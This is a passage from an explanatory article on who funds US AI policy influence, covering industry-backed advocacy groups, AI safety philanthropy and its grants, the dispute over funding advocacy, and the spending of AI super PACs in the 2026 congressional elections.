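By 2024 the group had turned to AI. Between February and June it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, which warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. Many urged people to write to their representatives against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming any bill. When Transformer asked for comment, the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, said it was informing people about China's plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, but he did not mention who paid for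 the campaign.

Those Facebook ads cost less than 1% of what American Edge spent that year. The group also sponsored political newsletters and published opinion articles, some of them on AI, but its tax return doesn't break down spending by issue. Counting its whole budget as AI money would exaggerate industry's spending, as would counting all of Amazon's lobbying, but the Facebook ads alone probably leave out most of the group's AI work.

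### Build American AI

Build American AI's purpose is much clearer than the source of its money. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group, another 501(c)(4), was launched as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC financed by the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI was to promote the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. A month later the two groups began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

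In February 2026 Build American AI said it had 500,000 "grassroots advocates". Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) notes that these people had signed online petitions or responded to other digital outreach, and weren't giving money. The ads that collected their names cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about a dollar per name, according to Google and Meta data in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Some of the ads called on Congress to act, so a person could have signed up believing the group wanted stricter rules. The list can still help in a meeting with a legislator, who can't easily tell a committed supporter from someone who once clicked on an ad about beating China.

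Accounts of who funds Build American AI seem to conflict. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, wrote in a text message in May 2026 that four entities were funding the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages along with denials. Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. OpenAI had already said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it.

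Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC that funds Leamer's group. In that case the denials would be literally true, but it would still be unclear how much OpenAI's wishes matter to the group. Build American AI endorsed a strict Illinois safety bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did, although the group had campaigned against state laws the year before. This could be a sign of influence, but the bill had already passed by then, and the group gave up little by endorsing it.

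Build American AI has since grown much richer. By the end of 2025, federal records showed only $500,000 reaching it from Leading the Future. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future had claimed in February to have raised more than $125 million, but Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists only about $75 million for the super PAC. The difference of about $50 million matches Build American AI's cash, so the larger figure may cover both groups. The difference could also be pledges that donors had not yet paid.

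The public may have to wait a long time to learn how much a 501(c)(4) group has raised or spent. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, such a group doesn't have to disclose these figures until its annual tax return, apart from money it puts directly into elections. American Edge didn't file its return for fiscal 2025 until September 2026.

The $50 million is for advertising, research and local organising in support of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Whether this is AI policy is debatable. Data centres determine how fast companies can build and run AI systems, but the local arguments are mostly about electricity bills, jobs and land. The industry's main data-centre association has run similar campaigns since 2024 through groups with names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*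 (Moore, 2026) found them in eight states, and the ads in five of those states had almost 54 million YouTube views.

### Think tanks and universities

Gifts to think tanks are harder to add up because the public record depends largely on what each recipient discloses. Many large think tanks publish donor lists, but these usually give ranges instead of exact sums, and a company's general gift may support work on trade or health as well as AI.

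Think tanks reply that donors do not choose their conclusions. The Brookings Institution, for example, has named companies such as Google and Microsoft as donors in notes attached to papers on technology policy. It describes their support as general and unrestricted, and states that no donation influenced the findings. This is better than American Edge's practice, because readers who know about the money can take it into account. Unrestricted money also gives a company less control than a commissioned study would.

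A grant without conditions can still matter. *Hall of Mirrors* recounts an unconditional $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear". One case can't establish that the gift caused the change. More generally, companies can decide each year whose funding to renew. A think tank whose scholars all write exactly what they believe may still grow because a company likes what they believe, while one with less welcome views has to find money elsewhere. This applies equally to think tanks that depend on safety donors.

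Some policy groups are much less open than Brookings. Before joining Build American AI, Leamer ran the Digital First Project, and congressional committees and the White House quoted him in that role. *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, a Transformer article about the project, reported that the political consultancy Targeted Victory had set up a non-profit, American Resolve, that appeared to be a channel for funding the consultancy itself. Leamer had earlier been a vice-president at Targeted Victory. An official who quoted him as the head of a technology policy project might not have known about that connection.

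*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. Most computer scientists don't write about regulation, and the figure doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings. But funding this widespread makes it difficult for a government to find an expert adviser on AI who has never had industry support.

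### What the records add up to

The lower figure of $10 million counts only the 2025 campaign for a national AI policy. The higher figure of about $200 million adds all $139 million that American Edge spent in fiscal years 2022 to 2025 and the $50 million that Build American AI held in August 2026. The true total for these two groups is probably well below $200 million, because American Edge spent much of its money on other issues and Build American AI had not yet spent that $50 million.

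Neither figure includes think tanks, universities or the data-centre association's state groups, so industry's total could be higher than either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. But that figure covers both super PACs and groups that hide their donors, so adding it to the $200 million could count some of Build American AI's money twice.

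## How much have safety donors spent, and how much of it went to policy?

Safety donors gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025. Between $140 million and $185 million of that went to AI policy, mostly for research, training and staff. Registered lobbying probably cost no more than a few million dollars. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research charity, spent $310,000 on lobbying that year. Donors' spending can therefore look very small or very large next to industry's, depending on which of these sums is used.

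### What Coefficient Giving spent

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of the money went to causes unrelated to AI policy, such as malaria, farm animal welfare and housing reform.

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its AI governance and policy team directed more than $140 million in 2025, according to the organisation's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. An outsider counted about $400 million in its published grants for AI safety of every kind that year, which would leave about $100 million for other work, such as courses and career programmes for people entering the field.

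These figures aren't exactly comparable. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the public database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Those other donors provided about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million in 2025. So some of the policy team's $140 million may be missing from the outsider's $400 million.

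"Policy" is also a loose label. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020, defines AI governance broadly enough to cover companies' own rules as well as laws. The team's grants pay for methods of testing AI models and protecting them from theft, and for meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Some of that work doesn't involve legislators at all. But the $140 million probably also leaves out some spending that does affect policy. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI and its risks, received $25.6 million in June 2025 under a different heading, and its courses may well supply policy groups with staff.

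Open Philanthropy once tried to separate out governance spending by guessing, for each grant it had made by 2020, whether governance accounted for less than 35% of the work, between 35% and 90%, or more than 90%. It put its $30 million grant to OpenAI in the middle band, so the governance share of that grant could be anything from $10.5 million to $27 million.

### The main policy grants

A total for the years before 2025 has to start from individual grants. The table lists some of the main ones, taken from Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and Open Philanthropy's lists. It shows each grant in full in the year it was awarded, even if the recipient had two years to spend it.

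| Awarded | Recipient | Amount ($ million) | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | 2.87 | Training and placing 15 fellows in AI or biosecurity policy |
| Apr 2024 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 0.83 | Salaries and running costs |
| Jul 2024 | Foundation for American Innovation | 0.42 | A final grant for AI safety policy work |
| Aug 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 3.00 | General support over two years |
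| Aug 2024 | Center for Responsible Innovation | 3.00 | General support over two years |
| 2024 | RAND | 6.00 | Its Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Nov 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 1.00 | General support |
| Feb 2025 | GovAI | 3.44 | General support and field-building |
| Apr 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 11.51 | General support over two years |
| Jun 2025 | Center for a New American Security | 8.32 | Its AI Security and Stability Program |
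| Jun 2025 | GovAI | 2.80 | General support |

The list is partial. For example, it leaves out the 2023 grants to RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation. It also leaves out a 2019 grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that later lent Ben Buchanan to the Biden administration, because that grant came before the period in question.

The fellowship is the clearest case of paying for policy staff. Open Philanthropy ran it, and it resembled the Horizon programme that critics later attacked. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) names all 15 fellows and their hosts. Five worked in government, including one in Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one in the Pentagon's policy office. The other ten went to think tanks and non-profits such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. The average cost was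 about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the hosts and the programme's running costs.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows. As a rough estimate, 50 placements at the 2022 price would cost about $9.6 million. Horizon's total budget is presumably larger, because it also runs workshops and a careers website. Still, the cost of one fellow for a year or two is very small compared with what a large technology company reports spending on lobbying.

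Think tanks have received much larger sums. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy studies AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. It received $828,049 in April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* (2024), and nearly 14 times as much a year later, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). GovAI, a British research institute, received several smaller grants, which Open Philanthropy described as general support or field-building. The Tony Blair Institute received $636,000 over two years to publish papers, hold roundtables and prepare policy briefings on AI.

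Two of Open Philanthropy's August 2024 grants, each for $3 million, are easy to mistake for one because the recipients have similar names. *Americans for Responsible Innovation — General Support* describes a grant to an advocacy group. *Center for Responsible Innovation — General Support* describes a grant to a separate non-profit that promotes AI issues, develops policy and runs educational programmes.

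The smallest grant in the table, $423,500, was Good Ventures' last to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (Good Ventures, 2024) describes it as operational support as the funding ended. The timing was awkward because Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress four months later.

### Estimating the earlier years

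The grants in the table total $14.3 million for 2024 and $26.1 million for 2025. The 2025 total is less than a fifth of what the policy team directed that year. Other recipients of more than $1 million in 2025 included the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the advocacy group Global Shield and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, but a few grants of that size don't account for the difference of more than $110 million.

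A total built from the public records is likely to be too low. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's count, found $28 million of technical safety grants for 2024. Berger put the figure at roughly $50 million, and Coefficient Giving later gave $46 million. The outsider may have stopped counting before the last grants of the year were published, but grants that were never made public could explain the difference equally well.

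There are two rough ways to correct for this. If the 2024 grants in the table made up the same share of the total as the 2025 grants did, Open Philanthropy's policy giving in 2024 was about $77 million. If policy giving instead grew as fast as technical giving between the two years, the 2024 figure was about $41 million. I wouldn't rely on either estimate, but both are far below the 2025 figure.

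There is only an upper limit on policy grants for 2022 and 2023. Shortly before the AI programme was renamed in October 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gave a running total of more than $450 million in grants since the programme began in 2015. That total includes technical as well as policy grants, so policy grants in 2022 or 2023 are very unlikely to have come anywhere near $140 million.

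### The other donors

Most figures for the other donors are outside estimates based on public statements and grant lists. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million through 89 grants. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million. Four smaller funders gave a combined $29 million or so. Including Coefficient Giving's $400 million, the total is about $554 million, though this counts a little money twice because some of these funds give to one another.

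It is harder to say how much of this went to policy, because Longview publishes few of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more open about its grants. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2026) lists a 2025 grant of $572,000 to the institute, a think tank, with more than half of it a matching pledge. The fund has also supported groups that lobby, including the CAIS Action Fund and Encode.

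Coefficient Giving's policy team accounted for about 35% of its AI safety giving in 2025. If Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic gave the same share to policy, they would add about $44 million, bringing the policy total to $185 million. But the share surely differs between them. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, all of which need governments to act, while Macroscopic also cares about the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

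The $554 million leaves out the Future of Life Institute, so the true total is higher. The institute is hard to categorize because it makes grants but also spends money on its own advocacy and has its own 501(c)(4). It received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

Forecasts for 2026 are much larger and much less reliable. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion to AI and biosecurity combined. One outside tally counts all of that as AI safety money and puts the total for all funders at nearly $1.8 billion. The tally also includes $350 million from Longview, a figure that assumes the second half of the year will match the first, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a critic who thinks safety money serves the labs would be unlikely to accept it as an independent donor.

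Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, was more cautious in March 2026. He wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. By contrast, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in gifts and investments within several years.

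### Three totals for 2025

The table sorts the donors' money into three classes. Each class contains the one above it, so the rows should not be added together.

| Class | 2025 total | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | $310,000 for the CAIS Action Fund; perhaps $2 million for all groups | One group's reported spending, plus a guess |
| Policy research, advocacy and staff placement | $140 million to $185 million | Coefficient Giving's own figure, plus an estimate for three other donors |
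| All AI safety giving | About $550 million | Mostly outsiders' estimates |

The $2 million estimate assumes that other groups pressing Congress on AI risk each spend as much on registered lobbying as the CAIS Action Fund. There are at least six: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Network, Encode, PauseAI US and ControlAI. At that rate, the seven together would spend about $2.2 million. Some probably spend more and others less, but even a total three times as large would be less than 5% of the policy money.

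Advocacy includes lobbying, but also briefings, public campaigns and reports written to win support for a bill. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025, estimated that about 2.5% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, or $20 million a year out of $800 million. The same person thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, and the total anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so spending on direct advocacy could be as low as $4 million a year or as high as $300 million.

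### Why funders prefer charities

The tax deduction for gifts to charities explains part of the pattern. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 gets no deduction for the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of income. Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves $341,250 in tax. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, while giving the same $1 million to a lobbying group would cost the full amount.

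Institutions face further obstacles to funding 501(c)(4) groups. A private foundation must monitor how the group spends its grant and can't pay for partisan work. Donor-advised funds, accounts that hold charitable money until the donor picks a recipient, often can't give to such groups at all, and many company schemes that match employees' donations can't either.

None of this stops Coefficient Giving from funding lobbying groups. It employs most of its American grantmakers through a company that is not a 501(c)(3). According to Impala, a database of non-profits, the 2024 money for Americans for Responsible Innovation came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. With billions to give away and a separate fund for the purpose, Coefficient Giving could support many more 501(c)(4) groups if it wanted to.

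Open Philanthropy's early writing on AI governance offers a better explanation. The funder worried that it couldn't tell whether some policies would help or do harm. Tighter American regulation, for example, might reduce the danger or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. The document uses a simple calculation to show why this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If a third of the failures do 100 units of harm instead, the expected benefit falls to 20 units (40 minus 20), at $50,000 each.

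Research that nobody reads is an example of the first kind of grant, and a lobbying campaign that turns one party against AI safety is an example of the second. On this reasoning, a cautious funder will choose research even if advocacy is just as likely to succeed. The argument is weaker when the funder is surer about which policies are good, and it leaves out the harm that waiting could do. Both points became central to a dispute among people who shared the same goal.

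### The dispute over advocacy

In spring 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), announced that the group would close within 30 days unless it found new money. CAIP existed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It had drafted a model bill that would license advanced AI and require independent audits, and over two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP, but Open Philanthropy decided not to. CAIP didn't find the money it needed and shut down.

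Green-Lowe set out the case against the funders in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought the ratio was backwards. In his view, the main problem was already well understood: AI companies profit from releasing products early while the public bears much of the risk. He argued that political pressure might change that incentive but more papers would not. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into detailed bills or promoted in Congress.

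He blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. From the public profiles of AI safety staff at five large funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and only five experts in political advocacy. The count depends on debatable choices. He treated work at a Washington think tank as research, and he counted a person with roughly a year of political experience as 15% of an expert. But only a very generous weighting of political experience would make advocates the majority.

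Green-Lowe also objected to how the funders made decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. He never learned what Open Philanthropy would have wanted CAIP to achieve, such as meetings, press coverage or changes to bills. This complaint seems fair even if the decision on CAIP was right. It also matters for the accountability version of the capture charge, because a funder that doesn't explain its standards to applicants is unlikely to have explained them to the public.

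But CAIP is a poor test of whether advocacy works. The former employee acknowledged that it had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding team members amid disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. CAIP could point to three draft bills that congressional offices had changed at its suggestion, but the employee said nobody really knew whether its work had made a difference. Green-Lowe was also arguing for the kind of grant his own group had just failed to get.

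The funders had some evidence for their caution. Berger called policy progress in 2024 disappointing and wondered whether safety advocates had overreached, noting that the original version of a California safety bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. Green-Lowe's side could answer that companies were always going to fight rules that cost them money, and that a movement with few advocates would struggle to fight back. Berger found it hard to say how much of the opposition was inevitable.

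In 2023 critics suspected Open Philanthropy's network of steering Congress towards licences for advanced AI. Two years later, the foundation declined to fund CAIP, which was openly campaigning for them, and this is some evidence against the capture charge. The foundation may have doubted CAIP's competence, and it had funded RAND, where Jeff Alstott circulated his own licensing proposal. Even so, a donor determined to get licensing through Congress would probably have paid somebody a few million dollars to lobby for it.

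Coefficient Giving has since moved somewhat towards its critics' position. In 2026 it set up a separate team for American AI policy under Caleb Watney, who took over the subject from Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the governance team. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* tells applicants that each new grantmaker will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. The governance team has advertised for a political and campaign strategist and, according to Coefficient Giving's *PO/SPO, Strategic Communications*, for someone to fund polling, coalition-building, training for spokespeople and advertising campaigns. Little of that work would have to appear in a lobbying report, so the donors could spend far more on persuasion while their registered lobbying stayed close to its 2025 level.

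## Who paid for the AI super PACs of 2026, and what did they spend?

Two networks of super PACs spent about $65 million on the 2026 congressional elections to influence how Congress regulates AI. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent about $38 million, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent about $27 million. The two sides' spending was much closer in elections than in registered lobbying. Four people, named in its filings, gave Leading the Future almost everything it raised, while most of Public First's money came through a group that doesn't name its donors.

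### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want a single national AI law in place of stricter state laws. It is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, helping candidates in both parties who were friendly to the industry and attacking its critics.

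The network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission, so each can appeal to its own party's voters without having to agree with the other. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Some ads used partisan lines that had nothing to do with AI. A Think Big ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called Chris Gober, a Republican whom American Mission supported, a "MAGA warrior".

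Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $50.1 million in contributions between August and December 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The other $100,000 came from Perplex AI, a company linked to the AI search firm Perplexity. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, the only contributions that Leading the Future (2026) reported for the first quarter.

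The two party arms also raised $750,000 themselves, according to NOTUS, from the investor Ron Conway and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software firm Palantir. That brings the network's total to about $75.9 million, 99% of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Citation Needed's tracker lists $80.8 million but seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big.

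The total could have been $25 million higher. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of that amount, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a bipartisan super PAC, also called Public First, passes most of its money on to them.

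Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February. The company wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The announcement included no limits on how the group could use the money, and journalists typically assumed it would pay for campaigns, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

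In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

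The restriction keeps Anthropic's own money out of the super PACs, but the gifts can still increase what Public First spends on elections. If Anthropic pays for the group's staff, research and policy ads, the group can save other donors' money for campaigns. Policy spending also raises the amount the group may spend on elections, because a 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which usually means keeping it below half of total spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on policy, it may therefore spend almost $40 million more on elections, provided that other donors supply the money.

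The line between policy work and election work is also unclear. One Public First Action ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The ad might count as public education because it didn't tell viewers how to vote.

Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million that six Anthropic employees gave directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and almost as much from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. Kate Woolverton, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000, according to Mission Local. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that Leading the Future had particularly motivated him.

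But the super PACs received far more from Public First Action. Transformer counted at least $5.5 million by the end of March. Over the next three months, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Those transfers total more than half of what the network spent on the whole election. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, none of that money came from the company, and the public doesn't know who provided it.

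Coefficient Giving and the other large safety donors may be among the unnamed donors, but no public record shows that they are. Several of the named donors belong to the same circles, and Transformer linked some of them to effective altruism and the AI safety community around San Francisco. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Coefficient Giving employees had given directly to two candidates who had championed state AI safety laws, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Coefficient Giving is also the main donor to Transformer, which compiled many of the available figures on AI election spending.

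The law caps direct gifts to a candidate at $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. These gifts are still useful because the campaign decides how to spend them. By the end of March, Anthropic's employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 and OpenAI's more than $300,000. Much of the OpenAI employees' money went to candidates on the opposite side from Brockman, including a combined $86,000 that sixteen of them gave Bores while Brockman's super PAC was attacking him.

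### Money outside the two networks

Meta has committed about $65 million to its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California. They concentrate on state elections because states have passed AI laws while Congress has argued over whether to override them. Totals based on FEC filings for congressional races therefore leave out Meta's money. Meta's commitment is about as large as what Leading the Future and Public First together spent on candidates for Congress, although Meta may not have spent all of it.

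Another industry-friendly group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend $100 million, according to Transformer. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks backs it. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. As a 501(c)(4), it would have to spend most of its money on activities other than elections.

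On the safety side, technology workers financed Guardrails Alliance. Curi reports that it raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Some Democrats objected that its strategy, which included opposing other Democrats, might help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

Curi also interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He began giving after seeing how much Leading the Future had raised, and didn't want AI companies to repeat the crypto industry's success in 2024. So some of the safety money was a response to industry's spending and might not have been given without it.

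### Money announced, raised and spent

The groups announced far more money than their super PACs spent. The table gives the figures for the two networks in millions of dollars.

| Network | Announced | Received by its super PACs | Spent on candidates for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 125 (January 2026) | about 76 | 37 to 39 |
| Public First | more than 80 (June 2026) | about 20 by the end of June | 23 to 27 |

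The two networks' announced totals add up to more than $200 million, the figure given in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). By the end of June, CNBC reported, the networks had spent at least $44 million on candidates. The announced totals include money held by affiliated non-profits, much of which could never go to elections.

Build American AI's money alone probably can't explain why Leading the Future claimed to have raised so much more than its filings show. In January, Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash. The super PACs' filings show about $51 million raised and just under $50 million in cash. If both claims were literally true, Build American AI would have raised about $74 million in a few months and already spent more than $50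 million of it, which is hard to believe because its one large campaign that year had a budget of only $10 million.

The total that Leading the Future announced probably included pledges as well as money received. Andreessen and Horowitz paid another $25 million in February, and Brockman had planned to give $25 million more. Together with the $51 million already received, that makes about $101 million, and Build American AI's own cash could account for most of the rest. If so, about a fifth of the announced total never arrived.

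Public First Action's announced total of $80 million is even harder to check. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group received $20 million of this in the last ten days of June, and that Anthropic had by then given only its first $20 million, so three-quarters of the total came from other donors. The group also spends on campaigns that don't support particular candidates. Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026) describes one that aims to win Republicans and other conservatives over to AI safeguards.

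Totals for money spent are more reliable because super PACs must report each independent expenditure, meaning spending that urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, using FEC filings through 11 November, puts spending at $36.0 million for lighter regulation and $26.8 million for stronger regulation. It excludes transfers between committees to avoid double counting.

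PaidForPolitics also leaves out Building the Future, a super PAC that Leading the Future's network added late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the super PAC's spending at $2.5 million. With that included, Leading the Future's network spent about $38.5 million, and the two networks together spent about $65 million.

Molly White's project Tech Influence Watch counted a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million for crypto and AI together, including $170 million for crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Stan attributes the $79 million to Leading the Future and Public First, but their filings show about $14 million less.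 The gap may come partly from differences in how the trackers read the filings and partly from spending by other AI groups.

Much of the $14 million may have come from the safety side. Super PACs favouring AI safety had spent nearly $28 million by late June, according to Transformer figures in Fortune (2026). That is more than PaidForPolitics found for Public First's network through November, so other groups must have spent some of it. If the whole $14 million came from the safety side, that side spent about $40 million, slightly more than Leading the Future.

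Curi's article gives a still higher figure of $48 million for safety groups and individual donors by mid-October. That figure includes personal donations, so it isn't comparable with a count of independent expenditures. It might also count both a donation to a super PAC and the ad that the donation bought. Campaign Legal Center's figure of $180 million for industry is high partly because it includes Anthropic, which makes a large difference to any comparison.

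### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and former Palantir employee. He was a main author of New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety, transparency and reporting duties on frontier labs. Leading the Future had made Bores a target by January, when it was involved in only one other congressional race.

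Public First was slow to respond, and by the end of March its super PACs had spent only about $470,000 supporting Bores. Public First Action and the bipartisan super PAC then sent about $13 million over three months to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of it on this race.

Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. PaidForPolitics puts Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for Bores at $15.0 million, while Citation Needed's page on the network gives $13.2 million. Both trackers published their figures after the primary, so later spending can't explain the difference. They may have handled amended or overlapping filings differently. By either figure, Public First spent more than half of its election money supporting Bores.

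Other groups helped Bores. Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000. The super PAC Dream NYC received $790,000 from Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, and $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works at OpenAI. Forty-five Anthropic employees gave $254,000 directly to the campaign.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, even though Public First had outspent Leading the Future by at least 1.6 to one. Leading the Future had kept a prominent supporter of state AI laws out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

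The result doesn't show whether the attacks worked, since nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away. Public First's support may also have hurt him, because rival candidates used it to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Having lost, Bores had an obvious reason to look for a consolation, but the race did attract national attention to AI regulation.

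### The general election

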